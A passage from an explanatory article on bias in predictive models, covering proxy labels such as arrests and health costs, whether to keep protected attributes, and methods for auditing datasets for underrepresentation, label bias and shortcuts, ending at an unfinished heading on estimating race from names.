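American courts use risk scores trained on arrests, although what they want to predict is crime. Suppose where people live has no effect on how many offences they commit, but police catch offenders more often in some areas. Two people with the same record live in different areas. These numbers are invented:

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
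| Arrests last year | 3 | 3 |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
| Offences last year | 6 | 15 |
| Expected offences this year | 8 | 12.5 |
| Expected arrests this year | 4 | 2.5 |

Three arrests imply fewer offences in a heavily policed area, where police catch more people, than they do elsewhere. Past behaviour only partly carries over into the future, so the example assumes that each person's future number of offences will be halfway between their past number and an average of 10. The person in the heavily policed area should then commit fewer offences than the other but be arrested more often. A model trained on arrests will correctly learn that living in that area predicts arrest, but anyone who reads its score as the risk of committing a crime will rank the two people the wrong way round.

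Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked this out in a model where every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and behaviour each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and behaviour in the two periods has a correlation of 0.4. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, then among people with the same past arrests its covariance with future arrests is

0.4 − 0.224 × 0.4 = 0.31,

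where 0.224 is the correlation between past and future arrests. Its covariance with future behaviour is

0 − 0.16 × 0.4 = −0.064,

where 0.16 is the correlation between past arrests and future behaviour. The signs are opposite, so neighbourhood should go. Their formulas also give the mean squared errors, on a scale where predicting the average for everyone scores 1.00:

| Model trained on arrests | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
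|---|---|---|
| Past arrests only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

With neighbourhood included, the model predicts arrests much better than a guess that treats everyone alike, but it predicts behaviour worse than that guess. Someone relying on an ordinary accuracy test would choose this model.

The researchers then turned to 25,918 real felony cases from a large American county. The data included later arrests but not later offences, so they had to simulate the offences. They assumed that a person's chance of offending again had log-odds of

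−1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + *ρZ*,

where *Z* is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed area. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43% if *ρ* is 0. In a heavily policed area it falls to 31% if *ρ* is −0.5 and rises to 55% if *ρ* is 0.5. The model without neighbourhood predicted the simulated offences better when *ρ* was negative, and the model with it did better when *ρ* was sufficiently positive. The data can't reveal which value is right, so this is a map of what follows from each assumption. It isn't evidence that courts should leave out neighbourhood.

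### Health-care data and the missing outcome

In medicine, the researchers had a measure closer to the true outcome. They used the public version of the hospital cost data, a synthetic copy that approximates the original patients' records, and trained two models to predict future costs. The long model had 150 predictors, while the short one had 128 and left out past costs, race, sex and age. The researchers then compared how many patients with at least three chronic diseases in the following year each model found.

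The short model found more of these patients however many places the care programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Both models used the same flawed label, but the short one had less information about who would be expensive for reasons other than illness.

The result is encouraging, but the researchers removed 22 predictors together, so the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the harm. They also measured need by counting recorded diseases, which misses any that went unrecorded.

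In other settings, a developer usually has no measure of the true outcome and has to assume the sign of *K*. The developer can compute the covariance with the proxy label from the data, but the covariance with the true outcome requires knowledge of how the label was produced. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small sample where possible, and otherwise simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions, as they did for crime. If the best feature set changes within that range, the choice depends on judgement and the developer should say so.

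They also prove that adding a feature never makes the ideal prediction worse if the proxy label equals the true outcome plus random noise unrelated to any of the features. So if the errors in the label really are random, a developer who drops postcode to be safe may lose accuracy and gain nothing.

### The case for keeping proxies and protected attributes

Many proxies carry information needed for a decision. A postcode may reveal both ethnicity and exposure to polluted air. A hospital that removed every feature associated with sex would lose its data on pregnancy and prostate disease, and most of its data on breast cancer. Even distance from the parental home may be relevant to whether a student really lives at a separate address. Removing features until nobody can infer the attribute would leave some models with very little information.

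Interpreting a feature correctly can require the protected attribute. Kidney equations include sex because women on average have less muscle and so produce less creatinine. For a 55-year-old woman with a creatinine of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre, the 2021 equation estimates a filtration rate of 44, while the version for men would give 59. Deleting sex and using the men's version for everyone would probably overstate her kidney function by about a third.

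Race is more disputed. Lesley Inker and colleagues compared kidney function estimates with direct measurements and found that the old race-adjusted equation overestimated filtration in Black participants by a median of 3.7 points. Deleting only the race term produced an underestimate of 7.1 points. Refitting the whole equation, as the 2021 version does, roughly halved that error but made the estimates for other participants less accurate. A race term can reduce the average size of the error, but the direction also matters because overestimating kidney function can delay treatment.

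Including race in a model of bowel cancer risk gives a stronger example of a benefit to the disadvantaged group. Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson (2024) analysed 77,836 American adults with no history of the disease. Family history of cancer, a standard predictor, worked less well for Black participants, perhaps because their family history records were less complete. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved the model's AUC among Black participants (p = 0.006) and raised their share of the high-risk group, which could give more of them access to screening.

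Obermeyer also led the hospital cost study, and the two findings are compatible. Race can help a model correct for a badly recorded feature when the label is sound, but when the label is cost, race helps the model reproduce the error by predicting lower spending on Black patients. Cancer diagnoses are a much better label than costs, though they can be incomplete if some groups get less screening.

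Kilbertus and colleagues show algebraically why a model may need the attribute in order to remove its influence. Suppose an employer predicts performance from qualifications *E*, which it regards as a fair reason for different predictions, and a supervisor's rating *X*. The rating depends on the qualifications, on sex *A* and on other things:

*X* = *αA* + *βE* + *N*.

If the model gives the rating a weight of *λ*, it also passes on the supervisor's bias, *λαA*. Without access to sex, the only general way to remove this bias is to set *λ* to zero, which also discards whatever the supervisor got right. A model that has access to sex can subtract *λαA* instead. For example, if supervisors take 5 points off women's ratings and the weight is 1, the model adds 5 points back.

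This works only if someone knows from other evidence that the deduction is 5 points. The law may also forbid an employer from adding points based on sex, even to undo an earlier deduction.

The benefit of including race or sex can also be smaller than a gain in accuracy suggests. Madison Coots and colleagues have argued that clinical models with and without race lead to the same decision for most patients. Patients whose decisions change tend to be close to the treatment threshold, where the expected benefits and harms of treatment are nearly equal. In such cases a hospital might reasonably give up a little accuracy to avoid sorting patients by race. It would still need to keep race in a separate file to check how the model treats each group.

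## Checking a dataset before a model is trained

A dataset audit checks the data for bias before the developer trains the decision model. The auditor writes down who recorded the data and why, compares the groups' sizes, base rates and missing values, tests how well the features predict the protected attribute, and looks for signs of label bias. A hospital that keeps patients' race in a separate file can use that file to make these comparisons and tests. Some of the checks require small test models to measure the data, but nobody uses these models to make decisions about people.

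The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Marina Ceccon and colleagues point out in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that the Act does not define how to do this. They propose a set of measurements, the Data Bias Profile, which covers group sizes, proxies and label bias.

### Recording where the data came from

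Some faults in a dataset cannbe found only by looking beyond the data itself. For example, a column of school grades from England does not show that teachers' judgements replaced exam results in 2020. An audit therefore starts by questioning the people who made the records.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard set of questions about datasets in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), inspired by the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet explains why a dataset was created, what it contains and leaves out, how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses it is suitable for, and who maintains it. The format is designed for data that someone deliberately assembled into a dataset. Clerks, nurses or inspectors record administrative data in the course of other work, so the developer usually has to reconstruct the answers by asking them.

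STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, published 29 recommendations in December 2024, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. Documentation should cover which groups the data include, how the categories were chosen, who is missing and why, and any known biases. Users should check whether a dataset suits their purpose and test how their model performs for groups at risk of harm.

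When records were kept for other purposes, the auditor needs to know who decided which people to test, audit or investigate, and whether payment depended on what the recorder wrote. The auditor also needs to know whether definitions or formulas changed during the period, and whether an earlier model influenced who was included in the data. In Rotterdam, somebody should have asked how the 52 people under 27 got into the training data. The auditor should also compare the label with the ideal target, as Obermeyer and colleagues recommend, because none of the measurements below can make that comparison.

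Researchers often skip this work. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* covers 467 studies and finds that most causes of bias remained unclear, largely because the studies did not analyse the context well enough.

### Comparing groups

Suppose an invented hospital wants to predict diabetes from its records, and Group B is historically disadvantaged.

| | Group A | Group B |
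|---|---|---|
| Patients in the file | 800 | 200 |
| Share of the file | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the population the model will serve | 70% | 30% |
| Patients with an HbA1c result | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) |
| Patients with a diabetes code | 80 (10%) | 14 (7%) |

The Data Bias Profile measures group sizes by the representation difference,

RD = (*n*ₐ − *n*_d) / *n*,

where *n*ₐ and *n*_d are the numbers of people from the advantaged and disadvantaged groups and *n* is the total. Here it is (800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6. An RD of zero means that the groups are the same size, and a negative one means that the disadvantaged group is larger.

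A difference of 0.6 between the groups' shares of the file means little without comparing it with the population, because a minority is smaller than the majority even in a perfect sample. In the population, the difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A representative file of 1,000 patients would include 300 from Group B, but this one includes 200, so a third are missing. The comparison should use the people the model will make decisions about, who may differ from local residents.

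The base rates suggest that diabetes is less common in Group B, but the hospital has tested a smaller share of that group. If every diabetes code followed a test, 17% of tested patients in Group A and 18% in Group B have diabetes. Unequal testing could therefore explain the whole difference in base rates. But perhaps fewer people in Group B had symptoms and doctors were right to test them less. The next step is to ask the doctors how they decide whom to test.

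An auditor should count the missing values in each important feature separately for each year and site. A gap that seems to affect a whole group may come from one clinic that uses different software.

### Testing how well the features reveal the group

To measure proxies, the auditor trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from the features that the decision model will use. The result is the sAUC, or AUC for the sensitive attribute:

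sAUC = AUC(*h*), where *h* predicts the attribute *s* from the features *x*.

If the attribute is sex, sAUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man. A value of 0.5 means the classifier could not use the features to tell women from men better than chance, and a value of 1 means the features reveal sex completely. The auditor calculates sAUC on records held back from training.

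Testing all the features together matters because several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. To find out which features are responsible, the auditor can remove the one most closely correlated with the attribute, retrain the classifier and repeat. If removing a feature hardly lowers sAUC, the remaining features contain much the same information.

In the datasets that Ceccon and colleagues examined, sAUC ranged from 0.68 for race in a sample of American census records to 0.998 for sex in chest X-rays. Male and female chests differ, so the second figure is expected and doesn't indicate a fault in the data. An sAUC near 1 means a model could treat the groups differently if doing so helped it predict the labels.

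### Looking for signs of label bias

Label bias is much harder to measure from the file alone. The profile's test checks whether a group's outcomes are harder to predict, which wrong labels can cause. If a fifth of the women with a disease have no diagnosis, the file will contain women with nearly identical features but opposite labels, and no model can separate them well.

The auditor trains an ordinary model on the recorded labels and compares its AUC for the two groups. A second comparison uses pairs of people from different groups. Let xAUC(*a*, *d*) be the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome from the advantaged group above a random person without it from the disadvantaged group. xAUC(*d*, *a*) swaps the groups. The separation difference is the average of the two gaps:

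SD = ½ [(AUCₐ − AUC_d) + (xAUC(*a*, *d*) − xAUC(*d*, *a*))].

A positive SD means that the model is better at separating people who have the outcome from people who don't when those who have it come from the advantaged group. For instance, it may rank healthy men above sick women more often than it ranks healthy women above sick men.

Ceccon and colleagues tested the three measures by introducing one fault at a time into each dataset. RD rose when they removed people from the disadvantaged group, SD rose when they changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, and sAUC rose when they added a feature correlated with the protected attribute. Each measure stayed fairly steady under the other faults. The main exception was in COMPAS, the data on American defendants, where SD hardly changed when labels were wrong. SD and sAUC also became unstable when very few members of the disadvantaged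 group were left.

These results show that SD can detect wrong labels scattered through a group, but real mistakes often follow a pattern. In the invented clinic, doctors missed 16 cases of diabetes in Group B, all among patients with low scores. SD is 0.11 when calculated from the clinic's files but would be 0.24 with the correct diagnoses and the same scores, so the faulty labels make the data look better. The doctors had overlooked a recognisable kind of patient and the model had learned to give such patients low scores, so the scores agreed with the labels.

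SD can also be high when every label is correct, for example because a disease has vaguer symptoms in one group. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ. A high SD is a good reason to check a sample of labels by hand, but the labels aren't necessarily reliable when SD is low.

### Is underrepresentation or label bias worse?

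Group size is the easiest property of a dataset to check, and according to the scoping review, clinical studies often use it to measure data bias. Ceccon and colleagues tested whether this focus is justified. They used seven datasets, one of them with two protected attributes, which gave eight dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they removed part of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They tested the models on unaltered data and repeated every experiment ten times.

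The table gives the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group. A positive label means the more desirable prediction, such as a high income or a disease that a doctor should treat. Adult contains 1994 US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and Folktables contains newer census data used to predict employment.

| Data and attribute | sAUC | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels changed | All positive labels changed |
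|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime in US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
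| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the disadvantaged group never changed the gap by more than 0.03, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Changing 20% of the group's positive labels had a significant effect in four of the eight pairs. On the Adult data, it raised the gap between men and women from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as removing every woman from the training data did.

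A likely explanation is that education and working hours predict a high income in roughly the same way for both sexes, so a model trained on data with few women can apply what it learned from men. Wrong labels are worse because the model learns something false about women from them. Group size can also be a poor guide to the gap. Folktables is 89% white and has the highest RD of the eight pairs, 0.78, but the second smallest gap.

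Strong proxies make label bias worse because they let the model apply what it learned from the wrong labels only to the disadvantaged group. When the researchers removed proxies from the Adult data one at a time, wrong labels had less effect on the gap. In a separate demonstration, removing only the feature most correlated with marital status made the Adult model much fairer but made little difference on Folktables. Adult has a column for household role with values such as "husband" and "wife", which probably explains much of its high sAUC for both sex and marital status.

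Wrong labels can still do harm in datasets with weak proxies, where the gaps between groups are small. In Folktables, the true positive rate fell for the advantaged group as well. The model could not tell the groups apart very well, so it spread the error across everybody, and a test that measures only the difference between groups misses most of that damage.

The researchers also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, the disadvantaged group may be better off if it is left out of the training data. With 20% of positive labels changed, omitting the group gave a smaller gap in six of the eight pairs, but in five of those six, the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation across the repeated experiments. Only the result for marital status gives the suggestion much support.

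### Why inclusion still matters

Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data on disadvantaged groups mainly to test models, because adding it to the training data often brings little benefit. They warn against treating their results as "a blanket justification to neglect inclusion efforts".

The design of the experiments supports this warning. The researchers removed people only from the training and validation data, not from the test data. In practice, a group that is missing from the training records is usually missing from the test records too, so nobody would know how well the model worked for it. The researchers also treated the original labels, including COMPAS's records of reoffending, as correct, so they could not measure any bias already in them.

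The results may not apply where the same features have different meanings in different groups, as heart attack symptoms do in women and men. Children are a more extreme case. Their bodies differ from adults' in ways that change with age, so a model trained on adult scans may be unreliable for them however good its labels are. According to Cincinnati Children's *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), children make up about 22% of the American population but less than 2% of the public medical imaging datasets in a study of more than 200.

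### Shortcuts from the way the data were collected

The Data Bias Profile starts from a protected attribute that someone has chosen, but a model can also rely on details of how an institution collected its data. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one for patients at high risk of cancer and one for general dermatology. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A model could learn to associate the ruler and the camera with cancer. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University warns that such a model could fail on smartphone photos, which have no ruler.

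Unberath and other researchers at Johns Hopkins and the FDA developed an audit called G-AUDIT to find such shortcuts. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *npj Digital Medicine* had published the study by July 2026. G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for every recorded attribute of the patient, clinic or camera.

*Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label. It is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*,

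MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two clinics each supply half the images, and cancer appears in 90% of one clinic's images and 10% of the other's. Half of all the images show cancer, so the uncertainty about any one of them is 1 bit. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is 0.53. G-AUDIT then adjusts the figure for chance and for the number of categories, so that different attributes are comparable within a dataset.

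*Detectability* measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the data it will receive, such as an image. The auditor splits the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one of them to predict the attribute, and then runs it on the part left out. After repeating this for every part, the auditor calculates the mutual information between the predicted and actual attributes.

A model can use an attribute as a shortcut only if the attribute is both related to the label (utility) and detectable in the images (detectability). If patients' insurance numbers are closely related to cancer but cannot be detected in the images, a model trained only on the images cannot use them. Skin colour may be easy to detect, but using it does not help a model predict the label if the two are unrelated in that dataset. sAUC is similar to detectability but does not measure utility, so it cannot show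 on its own whether a proxy would help a model predict the label.

### When an attribute only seems detectable

Measurements of how well models can detect an attribute can be too high when the attribute is correlated with the label. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with an earlier version of the method. The researchers invented an attribute that left no mark on skin images and assigned it more often to malignant lesions than to benign ones. Models still predicted it much better than chance, because they could recognise cancer and the attribute usually went with it. The error disappeared when the researchers measured detectability separately among images with the same label.

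This correction is right when the disease affects the data, as cancer affects a skin image. It can create a false association when the facts recorded in the data affect the outcome. For example, injuries and infections may be unrelated among all patients in intensive care. But among those who died, patients without injuries are more likely to have had a serious infection, because something other than an injury caused their deaths. A model could then seem to detect injuries from data on infections. Drenkow and colleagues therefore measure detectability across all patients in such cases. To decide whether to apply the correction, an auditor has to know or assume whether the disease affects the data or the recorded facts affect the outcome.

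The earlier study also tested whether the method could find faint marks. The researchers planted various artefacts in the images and varied how strongly they were associated with the label. The method recognised 32 of the 36 combinations as detectable. The four it missed all involved very light image compression, which had a negligible effect on the models' performance.

### Results from images, notes and intensive care

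The image dataset in the G-AUDIT study has 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size matter because they can reveal which clinic or camera an image came from. The researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions before the audit, but their model could still largely predict the original size. A check of only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three attributes with the highest combined risk.

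Skin colour's utility of zero means that knowing it barely helps predict whether a lesion in this dataset is malignant. A model trained on these images could still work better on light skin than on dark skin, or the reverse, because its performance also depends on how many images of dark skin there are and how clearly they show the disease. Utility does not measure either of these.

To estimate how much harm a utility of 0.05 could do, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, gave it a similar association with cancer, and trained models on the result. When they tested the models on images with the association completely reversed, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to the worst possible case, since a hospital is unlikely to encounter images with every shortcut reversed, but it shows that a weak association in the training data can have a large effect on a model.

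The second dataset contains 5,201 snippets of clinical notes that people had labelled for stigmatising language. The audit covered three tasks, about patients' credibility, compliance with treatment, and appearance or behaviour. In the compliance and appearance tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, although sex was more detectable than any attribute in the other two tasks.

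A model that relies on specialty may still treat groups differently. In these records, all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women, and about 95% of patients in the children's department were Black. Drenkow and colleagues conclude that a model would be more likely to pick up on specialty than on race or sex directly, but they do not rule out unequal performance between groups.

The third dataset has 34,386 intensive-care records with 40 features for predicting death. Many of the most detectable attributes were indicators of missing values, such as whether a patient's temperature was missing. This is unsurprising because a model can easily recognise the placeholder in a table's empty cell. Certain drugs and the use of a ventilator were also highly detectable.

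Some of these features are legitimate. Ventilator use, for example, is a sensible predictor of death because doctors put patients on ventilators when they are very ill. A missing temperature might indicate an emergency, or it might only show that one unit keeps poorer records. Legitimate features and record-keeping differences can both have high utility and detectability, so G-AUDIT cannot distinguish between them. The researchers say that someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether a feature is legitimate.

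### Deciding how much bias is too much

There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable dataset. Ceccon and colleagues offer their profile as a way to compare datasets but provide no cut-offs. Drenkow and colleagues say that utility and detectability are hard to compare across datasets, so an auditor can rank the attributes within one dataset but cannot assume that a value such as 0.05 is safe in every dataset.

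Some tools use thresholds. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, rates a risk as high if a test model can predict a sensitive attribute with 70% accuracy, although other settings may need a different threshold. It analyses embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a neural network converts images. In the toolkit's own tests on data without bias, three of its detection methods reported bias every time, and two more did so when the embeddings were long enough. Combining several methods, as the toolkit does, helps only if they don't all raise the same false alarm.

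Comparing the result with shuffled data better shows what chance can produce. The auditor repeatedly shuffles an attribute at random among otherwise similar records, takes the measurement again each time, and checks whether the value from the real data stands out. Pavlak and colleagues used 1,000 shuffles in one of their tests. This can show that an association is probably real, but the auditor still has to judge whether it matters.

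### Attributes nobody recorded and groups too small to measure

An audit can test only attributes that someone has recorded. Pavlak and colleagues could examine rulers as a possible shortcut only because other researchers had already recorded which images contained them. In that dataset, the source of the image was a greater concern than the ruler, followed by skin type.

Missing attributes cause a similar problem. Drenkow and colleagues excluded any skin image with a missing attribute, so their results describe only the images with complete information. If one clinic rarely recorded skin colour, most of its patients would drop out of the analysis. An auditor should therefore count the excluded records by site and by group before relying on the rest.

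Small groups make every measurement less certain. The German credit data contain 1,000 applicants, about 19% of them aged 25 or under. Each test in the experiments used a tenth of the data, which leaves roughly 11 young people with good credit in each test set, so reclassifying one of them changes the group's true positive rate by about nine percentage points. The original gap in this dataset was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

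Small samples are a bigger problem for people who belong to several groups at once. A file of 1,000 jobseekers might include only 50 women over 50 from migrant families. If 10% of such women generally find work quickly, the rate in the file could range from about 2% to 18% by chance alone. Merging groups gives steadier figures but can hide differences between them. *ShortKit-ML* combined Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one group in one of its datasets because each group was small, and acknowledges that this may conceal patterns specific to one of them.

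Gulamali and colleagues (2025) applied a tool called AEquity to overlapping groups. It uses learning curves, which track how a model improves as it receives more examples. The curves help a developer decide whether to collect more data on a group or choose a different label.

### Following up a warning

When an audit of skin images ranks the year of collection as the greatest risk, the auditor can ask which clinics supplied images each year and whether any of them changed cameras. If a cancer clinic joined in 2017 and supplied most of that year's images, the developer could add benign images from the same clinic and hold out all the images from another clinic for testing. But if the year reflects a real change in the patients the model will serve, balancing the years could make the model's predictions less accurate.

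The auditor should record the warning, the explanation and any correction in the datasheet. A later developer may use the same images to predict something else, and an attribute that was harmless for one label can be a shortcut to another. In G-AUDIT, the auditor can often reuse the predictions of each attribute for a new label, but has to recalculate utility and detectability.

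## Evidence from outside the dataset, and missing data on group membership

A dataset audit can show that a hospital recorded an illness less often in one group than in another, but not why. The group may be healthier, or doctors may be overlooking its illnesses, and the records could look the same in either case. Telling these explanations apart takes outside evidence or an assumption about how the records came about. Many organisations can't compare groups at all because they never recorded who belongs to which group.

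### Why the file cannot settle the matter

Suppose Group B has 1,000 members, 300 of whom are recorded as having an illness. It could be that 500 are ill and doctors have recorded 60% of the cases, or that 300 are ill and doctors have recorded every case. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measures label bias as the share of a group's positive cases that the records list as negative. That share is 40% if 500 members are ill and zero if 300 are.

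Let *p* be the share of the group that is ill and *s* the share of cases that doctors record. If doctors never record the illness in a healthy person, the recorded rate is

*r* = *p* × *s*,

which is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 in the first world and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 in the second. The file reveals only *r*, so any value of *p* from 30% to 100% fits it.

Adding features doesn't help. Suppose half of Group B is under 50, with a recorded rate of 18%, and the older half has a recorded rate of 42%. At least three worlds fit these figures:

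| | Under 50 | 50 and over | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| On file | 18% | 42% | 30% |
| First world | 30% ill, 60% of cases recorded | 70% ill, 60% recorded | 50% ill, 60% recorded |
| Second world | 18% ill, all recorded | 42% ill, all recorded | 30% ill, all recorded |
| Third world | 20% ill, 90% recorded | 60% ill, 70% recorded | 40% ill, 75% recorded |

The same holds for any set of features *x*. Any illness rate *p*(*x*) at least as high as the recorded rate *r*(*x*) is consistent with the file if the recording rate is *s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). Every such pair of rates gives each label, and therefore the whole file, the same probability, so no statistic calculated from the file, including the separation difference, can show which pair is correct. More records would give a more precise estimate of *r*(*x*) but still wouldn't show which *p*(*x*) is correct.

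Group A members with the same features are a valid benchmark only if those features indicate the same level of illness in every group, which is the point in dispute.

### Fairness measures calculated from a faulty label

Suppose a model flags 300 people in Group B, of whom 240 have the illness on file. According to the file, its precision is 80%. Group A's records are complete and the model's precision there is also 80%, so it appears to treat the groups alike.

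It does in the second world, but in the first, another 200 people in Group B are ill. If all 60 flagged people without a record are among those 200, the model has found 300 of 500 cases, or 60%. If none are, it has found 240, or 48%. The true gap between the groups is therefore between 20 and 32 percentage points, yet a developer who adjusted the model until the recorded rates matched would have stopped here.

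Some measures don't use the label, such as those that compare the share of each group that the model flags. They avoid this fault, but equal shares are a sensible aim only if the groups need help equally often, and the dataset can't be used to establish that either.

### A second measurement

A second measurement of the same thing can show which explanation is right, as laboratory values did when researchers compared them with hospital costs. Suppose an employer screens its staff with a blood test and finds 250 ill people from Group B, of whom doctors had already recorded 150, or 60%. If doctors recorded the same share of all ill people in the group, the 300 cases on file imply 300/0.6 = 500 cases in total, as in the first scenario.

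The calculation assumes that ill people who appear in one source are no more likely than other ill people to appear in the other. A list of prescriptions would badly violate this assumption, because the doctor who records an illness usually prescribes the drug too. If 225 of 250 people on such a list had a record, the calculation would give an estimate of 300/0.9 = 333 cases, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that its records were nearly complete.

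The second instrument can also have errors that differ by group, as HbA1c may. If two measurements disagree, at least one is wrong, but deciding which to trust takes medical knowledge.

### Testing people at random

The most direct solution is for the hospital to test everyone in a random sample, whatever their doctors thought. The random tax audits in the United States applied the same idea to tax returns.

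In this example, the hospital needs to test only people without a record. In the first world, 200 of those 700 people are ill, and in the second none are. If the first world were the real one and the hospital tested 20 of them, it would have about a 0.1% chance of finding no cases. If the two worlds differed less, the hospital would need a larger sample to tell them apart.

The method depends on the invited people attending. Suppose the hospital invites 100 of the 700, 60 come and 6 of those are ill. The estimated number of missed cases in the group is 42 if none of the 40 absentees are ill, and 322 if all of them are. The total number of ill people could therefore range from 342 to 622, even before allowing for sampling error.

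Random checks also burden the people checked, especially in welfare, where an investigation can mean a home visit. They reveal only existing facts, so checking a random sample of jobseekers can't show who would have found work without help.

### A second opinion without names

When the label is an opinion, a second judge can assess the same material without knowing who it is about, as in anonymous marking. Suppose caseworkers labelled 20% of Group B's files and 10% of Group A's as fraudulent. If reviewers who see the same files without names or addresses label 11% of Group B's and 10% of Group A's as fraudulent, most of the original gap probably came from information about the people that only the caseworkers had.

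This assumes that the hidden details were irrelevant to the question, that the reviewers could not guess them, and that the files are equally thorough. If inspectors searched Group B's homes more carefully, its files contain more evidence, and reviewers working without names will reproduce the gap. They can detect bias in how caseworkers judged the evidence but not in how inspectors gathered it.

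### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker's outcome test needs no new data collection. It compares how often decisions succeed among the people selected from each group. If inspectors find errors in 50% of their checks on Group A but only 30% of their checks on Group B, they seem to be checking people in Group B on weaker suspicion.

The trouble is that an average success rate can differ between groups even when inspectors apply the same standard to both. Suppose each group has 360 people, with these chances of having made an error:

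| Chance of an error | People in Group A | People in Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 160 |
| 25% | 100 | 180 |
| 75% | 100 | 20 |

Inspectors check everyone whose chance of an error is above 20%, regardless of group. In Group A they find 25 + 75 = 100 errors in 200 checks, a success rate of 50%. In Group B they find 45 + 15 = 60 errors in 200 checks, or 30%. An auditor using the outcome test would accuse the inspectors of bias against Group B, although they used the same standard for everyone.

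Now suppose they also check the 160 low-risk people in Group A, but not those in Group B. They find 8 more errors, bringing Group A's total to 108 in 360 checks. The success rate is then 30% in both groups, so the auditor would find no bias, although there now is one.

Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. The standard inspectors apply shows in how they treat people at the margin, whom they only just decided to check, but the average also includes people far above it. At the margin, the test gives the right answer in both cases, with 25% against 25% in the first and 5% against 25% in the second. But finding the margin requires knowing how risky each person looked to the inspector, which files rarely record in full. The threshold tests that Chang and colleagues suggest for laboratory testing try to estimate the margin, but they rely on assumptions about how risk varies within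 each group.

The same problem affects Sweden's model for checking parents' benefit claims. Its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for people with a foreign background as for other people. On a simple outcome test, this means the model was too lenient towards people with a foreign background, but the figure could equally reflect a difference in how risks are spread within each group.

The test also relies on the outcome being sound, which it isn't when a tax office counts unanswered letters as errors.

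### When no outside evidence is available

Sometimes researchers can't collect more evidence, for example because the records are old or the patients have died. They can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose the recorded illness rate is 40% in Group A and 30% in Group B. With recording rates *s*ₐ and *s*_b, the true rates are 0.4/*s*ₐ and 0.3/*s*_b. These are equal when

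*s*_b / *s*ₐ = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

So Group A is sicker if the share of cases that doctors record in Group B is more than three quarters of the share they record in Group A. If it is less than three quarters, Group B is sicker.

People who know the records can discuss whether such a ratio is plausible. Differences this large occur in the UK Biobank data, where white people with blood results in the range for anaemia were 0.63 times as likely as non-white people to have anaemia recorded. If the illness in the example were anaemia, the conclusion that Group A is sicker would be fragile.

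The result depends heavily on the range of ratios the analyst considers plausible. Someone who wants to approve a model can declare every ratio below 0.9 implausible. It helps to set the range before calculating anything, and to ask the doctors who made the records what is plausible instead of the developer who wants to use them. If ratios within the range still lead to both answers, the analyst has to report that the question is open.

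### Estimating race from a name and an address

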